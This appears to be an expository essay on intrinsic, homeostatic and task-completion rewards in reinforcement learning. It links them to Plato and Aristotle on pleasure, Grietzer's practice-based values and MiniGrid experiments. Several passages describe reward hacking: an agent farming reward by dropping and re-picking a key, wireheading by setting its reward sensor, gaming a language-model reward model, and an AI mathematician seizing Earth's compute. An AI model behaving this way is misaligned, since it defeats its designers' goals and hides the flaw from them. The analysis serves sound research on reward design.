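# Intrinsic Reward for Exercising Capacities and Task-Completion Reward in Reinforcement Learning Agents

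## Three things an agent can be rewarded for

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Most designers reward an agent for finishing a task, such as winning a game or reaching a place. Some reward it for relieving an internal need, such as a low battery, much as eating relieves an animal's hunger. Others reward it for using or extending its abilities, whether or not doing so achieves anything useful.

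Rewarding an agent for ability resembles an idea in Aristotle's ethics. He held, against Plato, that the unimpeded exercise of a capacity is good in a way that filling a lack is not. It is an open question whether a reward based on this idea avoids the problems of a reward based on satisfaction. Answering it requires formulas, experiments with trained agents and a few defined terms.

### The key, the door and the goal

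In this example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor. Cell 2 contains a key, a locked door separates cells 3 and 4, cell 4 contains food, and cell 5 is the goal. The agent can step left, step right, pick up, drop and open. It can open the door only from cell 3 while holding the key, and it eats the food when it enters cell 4.

The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment: which cell the agent is in, where the key is, whether the door is open, whether the food is still there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An *episode* is one run from the start to a terminal state, here cell 5. (Some tasks have no terminal state and simply go on.) The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

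$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor, γ, keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode never ends and favours quick success. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. At γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the value of the final reward, so the agent has no reason to hurry.

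Now pay the agent in the corridor in three different ways.

- *Task-completion reward* comes only when a checker judges that the task is done. Here it is 1 on entering cell 5 and 0 otherwise.
- *Satisfaction reward* comes from reducing an internal need. Give the agent a hunger number that starts at 0.5, climbs by 0.1 with each step and falls to 0 when the agent eats. The reward is the fall in hunger, so a rise in hunger counts as a negative reward. (Hunger then has to be part of the state as well.)
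- *Exercise reward* comes from using an ability, whatever the use achieves. Here it is 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key or opens the door.

The shortest route to the goal takes six steps, and the three schemes pay for it as follows.

| Step | Action | Task-completion | Satisfaction | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step right to cell 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Pick up the key | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
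| 3 | Step right to cell 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Open the door | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Step right to cell 4 and eat | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | Step right to the goal | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| | Plain sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | Return from step 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The behaviour is identical in all three columns. Under task-completion reward, the first five steps receive no reward and are worth taking only because they lead to the sixth. Under satisfaction reward, the amount depends on how hungry the agent was. If it had started at hunger 0, the same meal would have given a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.9. Under exercise reward, neither the food nor the goal affects the amount.

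### Internal and intrinsic

An *intrinsic reward* is computed by the agent from its own observations, knowledge or skills, and does not depend on success at a task set from outside. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish where a reward comes from (internal or external) from what kind of reward it is (intrinsic or extrinsic), and warn against confusing the two. The satisfaction reward is internal because the hunger number is inside the agent, but that does not make it intrinsic.

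Their example is a child doing homework. If he does it to avoid punishment by his parents, the motive is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he thinks it will get him the job he dreams of, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, because he does the homework for the sake of something else. If he does it because he enjoys a maths problem as much as a video game, the motive is internal and intrinsic.

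For machines, whether a reward comes from inside or outside is a poor way to tell kinds of reward apart. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) reproduces a model by Singh and colleagues in which every reward, including rewards for tasks in the outside world, comes from the internal part of the agent's environment.

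Following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, Oudeyer and Kaplan call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what those pieces mean. Surprise fits this definition because a formula for it compares what the agent expected with what it observed, and works the same way on camera pixels as on motor readings. Hunger does not fit, because its formula has to specify which number is the hunger reading. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore give the search for food or water, to keep the body's metabolism in balance, as their typical case of a motivation that is not intrinsic. Aubret and colleagues also class hunger as internal but extrinsic.

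The exercise reward in the corridor does not quite pass this strict test, because a person used knowledge of what the actions mean to decide that picking up and opening count as abilities and walking does not. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) notes that programmers also hand-coded the interesting events, such as turning on a light or ringing a bell, in a well-known 2004 system by Barto, Singh and Chentanez. To be intrinsic in Berlyne's sense, an exercise reward has to be based on detecting, from the agent's own data, when an ability is in use, which is much harder than giving a reward of 0.1 for picking up a key.

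A designer can combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, usually as a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, where either weight can be zero.

### Knowing and being able

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued in *What is intrinsic motivation?* that psychologists' theories of intrinsic motivation are not specific enough to implement as reward functions and are sometimes inconsistent. They proposed a typology of formulas instead, and its main division is still in use.

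*Knowledge-based* motivation compares what the agent predicted with what then happened. An agent of this sort might earn reward because the door did something it had not foreseen. *Competence-based* motivation compares a goal that the agent set for itself with the situation it actually reached. Here the agent might set itself the goal of standing in cell 4, try, and measure how far off it ended up. (There is also a smaller *morphological* class, which looks only at relations among the current sensor readings, such as two of them moving together.)

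The two main kinds of reward, for knowledge and for competence, are distinct, and an agent can have complete knowledge of something without any competence at it. For example, an agent that has never managed to open the door can predict with perfect accuracy that the door will stay shut. In 2008 Oudeyer and Kaplan thought that hardly anyone had explored competence-based models. Research on these models has since become a large field, mostly through agents that learn one *skill*, meaning one policy, for each of many goals.

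Many formulas of both kinds use two quantities from information theory. *Entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to determine an unknown value X. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose the agent stands in cell 3 before the locked door and chooses left, right, drop or open with equal probability, so its choice has 2 bits of entropy. With the key in hand, each action leads to a different result (back in cell 2, no change, key on the floor, door open), so the result reveals the action, and the mutual information between them is 2 bits. Without the key, three of the four actions change nothing, and the mutual information falls to 0.81 bits.

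Oudeyer and Kaplan classify *empowerment*, the best-known reward built on this kind of quantity, as knowledge-based motivation, because the agent has to estimate probabilities of outcomes and need not set itself any goal. The quantity seems to measure what the agent can do, but their two categories sort formulas by what the agent must compute, which does not always match what the reward seems to be for.

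### Four facets of competence

"Competence" is also ambiguous. Self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of human motivation, treats it as a single concept and one of people's basic psychological needs. Deterding and colleagues examined texts of the theory from 1985 to 2023 and found that the word referred to four different things. Lintunen and colleagues then looked for a reward formula to fit each one.

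| Facet | What the agent observes | A matching reward pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Its action caused a change, perhaps an unintended one | Change in the features it can control, with less pay for familiar states |
| Skill use | An occasion to use a skill, or that it is using one | States from which one can tell which skill is running |
| Task performance | It does well at a task it intended, at a level that takes skill | Closeness to a goal it set itself |
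| Capacity growth | Its skills are becoming stronger or more numerous | A recent rise in its success rate |

Aristotle's idea belongs in the second row. Ryan and Deci call it the "exercise ... of one's capacities". Here "exercise" can mean either using an ability or repeating it to strengthen it, as one exercises a muscle. Lintunen and colleagues classify the first as skill use and the second as capacity growth.

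The corridor example helps distinguish the facets. An agent that accidentally bumps into the door and rattles it has had an effect without using any skill. If it runs its door-opening routine on a jammed lock, it uses the skill but fails at the task, so it would receive a reward for skill use but not for task performance. When it picks up the key for the thousandth time, no better than the time before, it still uses the ability, but there is no improvement to reward.

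The formulas don't divide as neatly as the facets. A reward for *learning progress*, the recent change in an agent's competence or prediction error, appears in three of the four rows. Lintunen and colleagues use it to identify good occasions for using a skill, to find tasks of the right difficulty, and to measure growth itself. They also count one skill-discovery method, Variational Intrinsic Control, both as skill use and as growth in the range of skills. They read the overlap partly as support for psychologists' habit of treating competence as one need. For anyone who wants to reward exercise, the overlap is more of a warning, because a formula with that label may actually reward improvement. Such a reward stops once the agent has mastered everything it can, whereas a reward for use continues.

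Lintunen and colleagues propose these matches as examples and do not claim that the list is complete. They call for experiments on both people and machines to test whether the formulas produce the behaviour that the theory describes.

### The best policy and the learned policy

A reward also does not determine what an agent will do. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy, from every state. With task-completion reward and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy in the corridor takes the six steps in the table. A designer who knows exactly how a small world works can compute an optimal policy directly. Usually nobody has that knowledge, so the agent has to learn from its own experience. The *learned policy* is the one this process produces, and it may not be optimal.

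The two differ most simply when the agent never comes across the reward. An agent that picks among its five actions at random will find the six-step route in its first six moves once in 15,625 tries, and until it reaches the goal, every state looks equally worthless to it. Longer episodes increase its chances, but larger worlds reduce them. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as its example. The player moves between rooms collecting objects such as door keys, and is rewarded only for finding an object or reaching a room's exit. Simple random exploration almost never gets that far, so the agent has nothing to learn from. This problem, which has little to do with Aristotle, is the main practical reason engineers took up intrinsic rewards.

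Plentiful reward does not close the gap either. Murphy points out that, for many common types of policy, methods that adjust the policy directly are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. Q-learning, which instead learns how much return to expect from each action, may not converge when a neural network or another approximation replaces an exact table of values.

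The learned policy sometimes suits the designer better than the policy that maximizes the reward. With the exercise reward in the corridor and no step limit, the agent earns most by never reaching the goal, because it can drop the key and pick it up again for as long as the episode lasts. If training stalls before the agent discovers this, the designer sees it fetch the key, open the door and wander on to the goal, and has no reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

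## The argument that activity is better than satisfaction

The contrast between satisfaction reward and exercise reward follows an old disagreement about pleasure. Plato described pleasure as refilling something that has run low. His student Aristotle replied that pleasure belongs to using a capacity that is in good working order. Both wanted to know how much pleasure contributes to a good human life. Their arguments depend on how pleasure relates to lacks, goals and time, and a designer can examine the same relations in a reward formula.

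### Pleasure as refilling

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Callicles, who thinks the best life is one of large appetites and the means to feed them. Socrates asks him to picture two men who keep jars of wine, honey and milk, all of them scarce and hard to get. One man has sound jars, so he fills them and has no further trouble. The other man's jars leak, so he has to pour day and night and suffers terribly if he stops. Callicles replies that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone, with neither joy nor pain, and that a pleasant life needs as much as possible flowing in. Socrates points out that if a lot flows in, a lot must also flow out, so the holes must be large too.

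Neither Socrates nor Callicles disputes that this kind of pleasure comes with the pouring and ends when the jar is full. If so, anyone who wants the pleasure for its own sake has a reason to keep the jar leaking. Socrates uses this point against Callicles, and it is also a warning for a designer who rewards an agent for filling a jar.

Plato's *Philebus* develops the idea in more detail. Price (2017), in *Two Lectures on Varieties of Pleasure in Plato and Aristotle*, starts from its picture of a living creature as a harmony whose disruption causes pain and whose restoration causes pleasure, so hunger is a disintegration and eating is a refilling. A hungry person who expects dinner also enjoys the prospect while the hunger still hurts. Wolfsdorf, in *Aristotle on Pleasure and Ἐνέργεια*, notes that on Plato's view a restoration too slight to notice gives no pleasure, so pleasure is a *perceived*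 restoration.

The lack, however, can go unnoticed. People enjoy fine colours and shapes, most smells, sounds and learning without first feeling a need for them. Plato calls these pleasures pure and says they fill lacks nobody felt, so in his theory every pleasure is still some kind of transition. Price reports that Socrates infers from this that pleasure belongs in a different class from the good. A transition exists for the sake of the state it leads to, and the value lies in that state.

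### Aristotle's reply

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle suspects that the theory that pleasure comes from filling a lack is a generalisation from food. People who have gone short of food feel pain and then enjoy the meal. But learning, smells, many sights and sounds, memories and hopes give pleasure with no pain beforehand, and he sees no lack that they could fill. Plato proposed unfelt lacks largely to explain these cases, so the two disagree about whether to count a lack that nobody notices. It's hard to see what could show Plato wrong if he can always posit such a lack, but this also means his theory explains less.

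Aristotle also argues that pleasure is not the refilling itself. If it were, the body would feel the pleasure, since the body is what takes in the food or water, and he thinks it plainly does not. A person may still be pleased while the refilling goes on. On Wolfsdorf's reading, the body's rehydration is a process the drinker is not aware of, and the pleasure is a conscious event that happens at the same time.

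In Book VII, Aristotle says the pleasure is the activity of some part of the person that is still working well, rather than the refilling itself. Price explains this through convalescence, in which a patient both recovers health and exercises the health that remains, and only the exercise is pleasant. Wolfsdorf finds Aristotle's answer obscure. Thirsty people enjoy even sharp and bitter things, so thirst seems to distort their taste, and Aristotle never makes clear whether the pleasure belongs to the appetite, to tasting or to both. This is a weakness in his account because drinking when thirsty is the case that the refilling theory explains best.

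In Book VII, chapter 12 (1153a13–15), Aristotle defines pleasure as an unimpeded activity of the natural state and rejects the definition of it as a perceptible process. In Price's translation, pleasures "attend not acquisition but use". The Greek word for activity is *energeia*, which Wolfsdorf translates as "activation", meaning the use of a capability as opposed to merely having it. An animal with its eyes shut still has sight, and it activates that sight when it looks at something.

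In Book X, chapter 4 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle contrasts an activity with a process that aims at a product. Building a temple takes time and is complete only when the temple is finished. Its stages, such as fitting stones together and fluting a column, are each incomplete and differ in kind from one another. Seeing is complete at every moment, and continuing longer adds nothing to its form. Aristotle argues that pleasure is like seeing in this respect.

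Aristotle then says that pleasure *completes* an activity, which Wolfsdorf distinguishes from an activity being complete. Seeing is complete because no part of it is still to come, whereas pleasure completes an activity by adding to its worth as a further end, like the bloom on people in their prime. Book VII had said that pleasure is the activity, but Book X treats it as something extra. Price thinks the two books are compatible, while Wolfsdorf thinks Aristotle's view developed. Wolfsdorf adds that even in Book X, Aristotle never says what pleasure is, only what sort of thing it is.

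Aristotle opens the *Ethics* by distinguishing ends that are activities from ends that are products. Where there is a product, he says, it is better than the activity that makes it, so activity is not always better than its result. The end of shipbuilding, for example, is a ship. His view gives no support to paying a shipbuilder for hammering whether or not he ever produces a ship. Exercise reward does something similar when a designer applies it to a task with a product.

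### Three questions for a reward signal

The dispute suggests three questions to ask about any reward:

1. Does it require a lack first?
2. Does it give the agent a reason to stop, or a reason to recreate the lack?
3. Can the agent get it without the activity?

This is an analogy about incentives, and it makes no claim that an agent feels pleasure, or feels anything.

We have to judge whether a reward requires a lack by looking at its formula. Otherwise we could posit unfelt lacks, as Plato did, and describe any reward that has a maximum as filling a shortfall. The hunger reward from the corridor requires a lack, because hunger has to rise before a meal can give much reward. (Researchers call such rewards homeostatic, after the way the body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady.) More surprisingly, the corridor's exercise reward also requires a lack, since the agent can only pick up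 a key that it isn't holding.

Aristotle observes in Book 7 that people who cannot enjoy other pleasures deliberately recreate the lack. They "manufacture thirsts" for themselves, which he thinks unobjectionable when the thirst is harmless and bad when it does harm. The corridor agent does the same when it drops the key in order to pick it up again. Repeating a rewarded event in a loop is called *farming*. The hunger reward discourages the equivalent trick by subtracting 0.1 for each step's rise in hunger. If the designer removed that penalty and kept supplying food, the agent could earn reward by letting itself go hungry and then eating.

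The corridor's exercise reward has this flaw because picking up a key is a process in Aristotle's sense. It has an end point, and once the agent reaches it, the agent must drop the key before it can pick it up again. Dropping the key and picking it up takes two steps and earns 0.1, or 0.05 a step. If the designer instead gave a reward of 0.05 for every step on which the agent carries the key, the agent would earn as much without ever dropping it. It would then have no reason to recreate the lack, but it would still have a reason to keep carrying the key forever.

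Aristotle has an answer to that for people. He says in Book 7 that activities that cannot go beyond what is good do not allow excessive pleasure either, so no one can have too much of them. Yet nobody is pleased all the time, and he explains this by fatigue, since human beings cannot keep up any activity continuously. Some things also delight people less once they are no longer new, because the mind is at first intensely active about them and then relaxes. A program does not tire unless somebody builds fatigue into it. Satisfaction reward has an advantage over exercise reward here, because an agent rewarded for filling a jar has a reason to stop pouring when the jar is full.

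The analogy is weakest on whether an agent can get the reward without the activity. Aristotle holds that nobody can have the just man's pleasure without being just, or the musical man's without being musical. He also thinks that an activity's own pleasure improves it, so that people who enjoy geometry become better geometers, while pleasure from another source interferes. Flute-lovers stop following an argument when they overhear a flute, and theatre audiences eat more sweets when the actors are poor. In his account, good activity guarantees its own pleasure, and Price stresses that this link is no accident. In a machine, the link is only as reliable as the detector that produces the reward. An agent that can set the "key in hand" reading directly gets its reward without touching a key, even if the reward is called "exercise". This is *wireheading*: acting on the reward signal or its inputs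 so that reward no longer depends on the intended activity.

### What "unimpeded" could mean

An exercise reward closer to Aristotle's idea would be given only for *unimpeded* activity. No agreed formula for this exists, partly because Aristotle never lists the impediments. He says in Book 7 that a happy person needs bodily goods, external goods and good fortune so that nothing impedes the exercise of their faculties, but that too much good fortune is itself an impediment. Price thinks the range of relevant conditions must be indefinite. A migraine can spoil the sight of a beautiful thing even if the eyes are sound, and a rival pleasure may spoil it too. What counts as an impediment also changes with the person's state. Price suggests that the bitterness of an ale is no impediment to a thirsty man but becomes one when his thirst has gone.

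Wolfsdorf adds that hunger and thirst are impediments, because a hungry or thirsty body is not intact. They are internal to the person but external to the faculty in use, such as taste. Strictly speaking, the pleasure of relieving a need is therefore impeded, and Aristotle counts it as pleasure only in a qualified sense. This account presupposes that a creature has a natural state, which an agent lacks until a designer decides which of its states are normal.

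Three measurable quantities might fill the gap: the agent's success at goals it has chosen, its recognisable use of a skill, and the number of outcomes it can reach. The agent in cell 3 that tries its key on a jammed lock can again serve as an example.

The attempt scores 0 when measured by success at the chosen goal. This measure matches the everyday sense of "impeded", but it makes the attempt's value depend on its final result, as with the temple.

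If the measure is recognisable skill use, the jam may not matter, as long as an observer can see the agent working the key in the lock. But if the observer sees only the agent's cell, the key's location and whether the door is open, a failed attempt to open the door looks the same as walking into it, and the skill is no longer recognisable. This measure is the closest to Aristotle's "use", but it does not capture whether the use goes well, since a violinist with a broken string is still recognisably playing.

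With a working lock, the result carried 2 bits of information about which of its four actions the agent had picked at random. Jamming the lock reduces this to 1.5 bits, because the actions right and open then both change nothing and only three results remain. Empowerment, which is based on this kind of quantity, reflects obstacles well, but it measures what the agent could do next, so an agent that stands still with every option open can score highly. This is closer to having sight than to seeing, and Aristotle denied that happiness could be a mere disposition, because someone who slept their whole life might then have it.

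These candidates give different answers even for one jammed lock, and Aristotle's work doesn't settle which is right. A designer therefore has to choose one, and that choice determines which behaviour the agent learns.

### "Promote x x-ingly"

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) is the current version of a modern proposal in the same tradition. Grietzer argues that much of what people value fits the formula that an agent should "promote x x-ingly" (honesty honestly, kindness kindly, art artistically), and is neither an outcome to maximise nor a rule to obey. Mathematicians, for example, care about the future of mathematics, but they try to influence it mainly by doing good mathematics. He calls an activity with this structure a *practice*, a term he adapts from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

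Grietzer gives a first version of how such an agent would choose. Every possible action *a* gets a rating *x(a)* for how well it exemplifies the quality in question. The agent adds a bounded utility for that rating to a more tightly bounded utility for the total rating it expects from its own later actions:

$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{later}} \mid a]\big)$$

"Bounded" means that each term has a ceiling, and the ceiling on *g* is lower than the ceiling on *f*. Grietzer states this in words and does not specify the functions. In an invented example, a mathematician's actions get ratings from 0 to 10, *f* is the rating itself, and *g* = 3*X*/(*X* + 100), which approaches 3 but never reaches it.

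| Action | Rating now | Expected later total | *f* | *g* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a strong theorem | 9 | 100 | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Write a survey that attracts collaborators | 8 | 900 | 8 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| Publish a faked proof to win an enormous grant | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The agent writes the survey, which lowers present quality by one point but raises the future term by 1.2. It refuses to fake the proof because faking loses 8 points now and can add at most 1.5 to the future term, however large the promised future benefit, since the theorem already brings 1.5. An agent that maximised the total of all ratings would choose the fake by a wide margin.

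Bounds alone don't make this a sensible way to pursue *x*. The quality must also be *self-promoting*, which typically means that acting with more *x* now increases the *x* of the agent's later actions. Good mathematics seems to qualify. Grietzer relies on an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics in one sense tends to lead to more good mathematics in others. Extravagance doesn't qualify, because lavish spending today leaves less to spend tomorrow. In The Gradient, Grietzer calls this requirement *material efficacy*, meaning that under ordinary circumstances promoting *x* x-ingly must compete with maximising *x* directly. His example of unusual circumstances is a billionaire who offers mathematics 100 billion dollars if a leading mathematician will do some long division by hand.

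The scheme does not need anything to run low before an action can earn a high rating. It also does well on stopping, because the ceiling on the future term limits what the agent will sacrifice now to secure more *x* later. It is weaker at preventing the agent from getting the reward without the activity. In an appendix on reinforcement learning, Grietzer suggests that a reward model, probably built from a language model, should supply the ratings. An agent could then learn to produce work that the model rates highly but that isn't good. He does ask that designers be able to use the trained agent to build a reward model that human experts judge to capture *x* better, and that they be able to repeat the process.

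The boundary of the activity is also unclear. A mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to the office, and perhaps buys amphetamines. Grietzer asks which of these count as doing mathematics, and whether an AI mathematician that harvests the Earth for computing power would be too. He thinks practices have natural boundaries, which may hold best when a separate "support practice" handles supplies and maintenance. He calls the prospects good but not simple.

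A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, objected more bluntly, calling it "meaningless, or tautological". The commenter asked for a formal definition and predicted circular arguments or an infinite regress. In reply, Grietzer pointed to the two-term formula and the condition that *x* be self-promoting. The commenter answered that a formal definition has to rest on axioms or measured quantities, and that more elaborate sentences cannot remove the circularity.

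Grietzer can answer part of this objection. Once the ratings exist, the formula is an ordinary calculation, and whether *x* is self-promoting is a factual question, to which the answer is no for extravagance. The objection is stronger against the ratings themselves. On Grietzer's account, a piece of mathematics is excellent partly because it tends to bring about more excellent mathematics, which is circular. He anchors the idea in things people can judge separately, such as elegant proofs and clear expositions. In a footnote he also suggests a partial model, PageRank, which scores a web page by the scores of the pages linking to it and yields definite numbers even though its definition refers to itself. The slogan is still empty for some values of *x*, such as efficiency, because promoting efficiency efficiently is what any competent maximiser already does.

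Even with good ratings, training might not produce an agent of this kind. According to the appendix to The Gradient's essay, rewarding actions high in *x* must generalise to new situations, and such actions must usually build up the means for more of them. An aspiring actor could become President of the United States first and get calls from great directors afterwards, but could also start in regional theatre, where good acting brings better directors, more skill and a reputation. The agent must also be able to improve at both *x* and every other capability that training rewards, without trading one for the other. A kind engineering manager may never be as effective as a ruthless one, but can keep getting more effective without becoming less kind.

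In the earlier post, Grietzer was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement would give an agent the two-term structure, even if *x* met his conditions. Many human values seem to have this structure, which he took as a sign that it is fairly natural. But he allowed that producing it might need an especially sophisticated reward mechanism, or some feature of human minds and the human world that a training environment lacks. The 2026 essay is more confident that such values would be stable once an agent had them, but it reports no experiment in which training produced them.

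## Reward for relieving a need

In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals choose their actions to reduce a *drive*, a measure of how far the body is from the state it needs. Konidaris and Barto later built a reinforcement learning reward from a weighted sum of such drives, according to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021). In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin then defined reward as the amount by which drive falls.

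Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals eat before they are hungry or shiver before they are cold, since these actions don't yet relieve a need. Keramati and Gutkin's model accounts for this behavior because the agent learns which actions prevent a later rise in drive. Their simulated animal learned to warm itself in response to a cue that came an hour before an injection of alcohol that would have cooled it.

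### Drive and reward

Each need has a *setpoint*, its ideal level. Keramati and Gutkin take each need's distance from its setpoint, raise it to the power *n*, add up the results and take the *m*-th root:

$$D(h)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

In a simple case, a need is satisfied at 0, *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, so the drive is the sum of the squared needs. The agent in the corridor has three needs, which are to see new things, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, so the agent's initial drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. For now, needs don't grow, picking up the key or opening the door brings the matching need to 0, and each new view lowers the need to see new things by 0.1.

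| Event | Explore | Grasp | Open | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
| Pick up the key | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Open the door | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| See a new view | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Four more new views give rewards of 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, after which no reward remains. This scheme rewards the same two events as the corridor's exercise reward, but a second pick-up gives no reward unless the need to grasp has grown since the first. A designer can therefore make using an ability a need, and the reward then behaves like satisfaction even though the agent gets it by exercising a capacity.

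Squaring also makes the same reduction in a need more rewarding when the need is larger. Reducing a need from 1 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.75, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0 gives only 0.25. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this property because hungrier rats work harder for food. They also wanted a strong need to reduce the reward for relieving a different one, just as hunger reduces interest in sex. This second property requires *m* to be greater than 1, so the sum of squares doesn't have it.

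An agent that overshoots a setpoint loses reward. In one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the setpoint and could move one unit up or down each turn. On average they settled at the setpoint, and none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 turns.

### The ceiling on total reward

Without discounting, the rewards from an episode of *T* steps add up very simply:

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T$$

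In the sum of an episode's rewards, every drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. Drive can't be negative, so an agent that starts with a drive of 0.75 can't collect more than 0.75.

This remains true when needs grow. If all three needs in the example rise by 1/40 in a step when the agent does nothing useful, the drive rises from 0.75 to 0.827 and the agent loses 0.077 in reward. It can recover the 0.077 by relieving its needs later, but it makes no net gain.

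Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, shows that discounting doesn't raise the ceiling. A drive *D_t* in the middle of the episode enters the sum twice: as a loss with weight γ^(t−1) when one step ends, and as a gain with the smaller weight γ^t when the next begins. The difference is a charge of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1)*D_t*, which gives

$$G = D_0-\gamma^{T-1}D_T-(1-\gamma)\big(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big)$$

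Neither of the amounts taken away from the starting drive can be negative, so the return never exceeds it.

Suppose the drive falls from 0.75 to 0.5, then to 0.25, then to 0. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards of 0.25 have a discounted sum of 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.2025 = 0.6775. The formula gives the same number, 0.75 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25). To receive the full 0.75, the agent would have to reduce its drive to 0 in the first step.

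The penalties explain why, as Keramati and Gutkin showed, the policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted distance from the setpoints when γ is below 1. At γ = 1 the penalties vanish, so an agent that stays close to starvation for 600 steps and eats at the last moment receives as much total reward as one that eats at once. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the equivalence and notes a connection with reward shaping, which adds reward without changing the best policies.

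The ceiling holds only if the reward equals the actual change in drive. Keramati and Gutkin think that animals estimate from taste and smell how much a food will relieve their need, and that reward follows this estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that sent the same water straight to the stomach. They explain the appeal of saccharine, which has no calories, in the same way. When reward follows the estimate, the terms in the sum no longer cancel, because each sip of saccharine is rewarded even though hunger stays the same. Keramati and Gutkin modeled very palatable food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for eating it, and their simulated animal then kept eating past its setpoint.

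### The case for bounded objectives

If more of something always earns more reward, an agent always has a reason to get more of it, and an extreme action may be worth the side effects. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; early versions co-authored with Joel Pyykkö) argues that objectives with an "enough" point reduce the incentive for extreme actions by limiting what the agent can gain from them. Pihlakas also expects such objectives to weaken the effect of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Having several needs should help too, since extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

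A ceiling on reward limits how much an agent can gain, but not what it might do to make that gain certain. An agent rewarded for exactly one meal could still build a fortress around it if building the fortress had no downside for the agent. Pihlakas relies on the agent's other objectives to prevent this, because building the fortress should set those objectives back too much.

Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test agents on objectives of this kind, with penalties for having too little or too much. Pihlakas argues that agents should not be able to game the scoring, because it combines several objectives with diminishing returns. But standard learning algorithms did badly. In the simplest world with a homeostatic need, where the agent has to eat neither too little nor too much, a program of hand-written rules averaged 8.2 and an agent acting at random averaged −90.8. Three common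 algorithms, each in three versions and trained for about a million steps, averaged between −90.7 and −92.4. One of them, DQN, did as well as the hand-written rules when there was no upper limit on eating, so it could find food and eat it.

These averages don't separate agents that starved from agents that overate, and better tuning might have helped. Still, they suggest that an objective can be hard to learn even when it is bounded and simple enough to satisfy with hand-written rules.

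### An action that resets every need

Metoyer tested whether the ceiling protects a satisfaction reward from misuse. The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for finishing at step *t* is 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, where *T* is the time limit, so the reward for a quick solution is almost 1.

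Metoyer added the three-need reward from the table above to this task-completion reward. All three needs start each episode at 0.5 and grow by a fixed amount at every step. The agent observes its needs and a 7×7 patch of the grid.

The agents learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used method that directly adjusts the policy, here a neural network that gives each of the seven available actions a probability. After each batch of experience, PPO estimates every action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. In most runs Metoyer also *normalised* the advantages, rescaling them within each small batch to an average of 0 and a typical size of 1. Each agent trained for two million steps with γ = 0.99. Most settings had 20 *seeds*, or separate training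 runs with different random numbers. A seed counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

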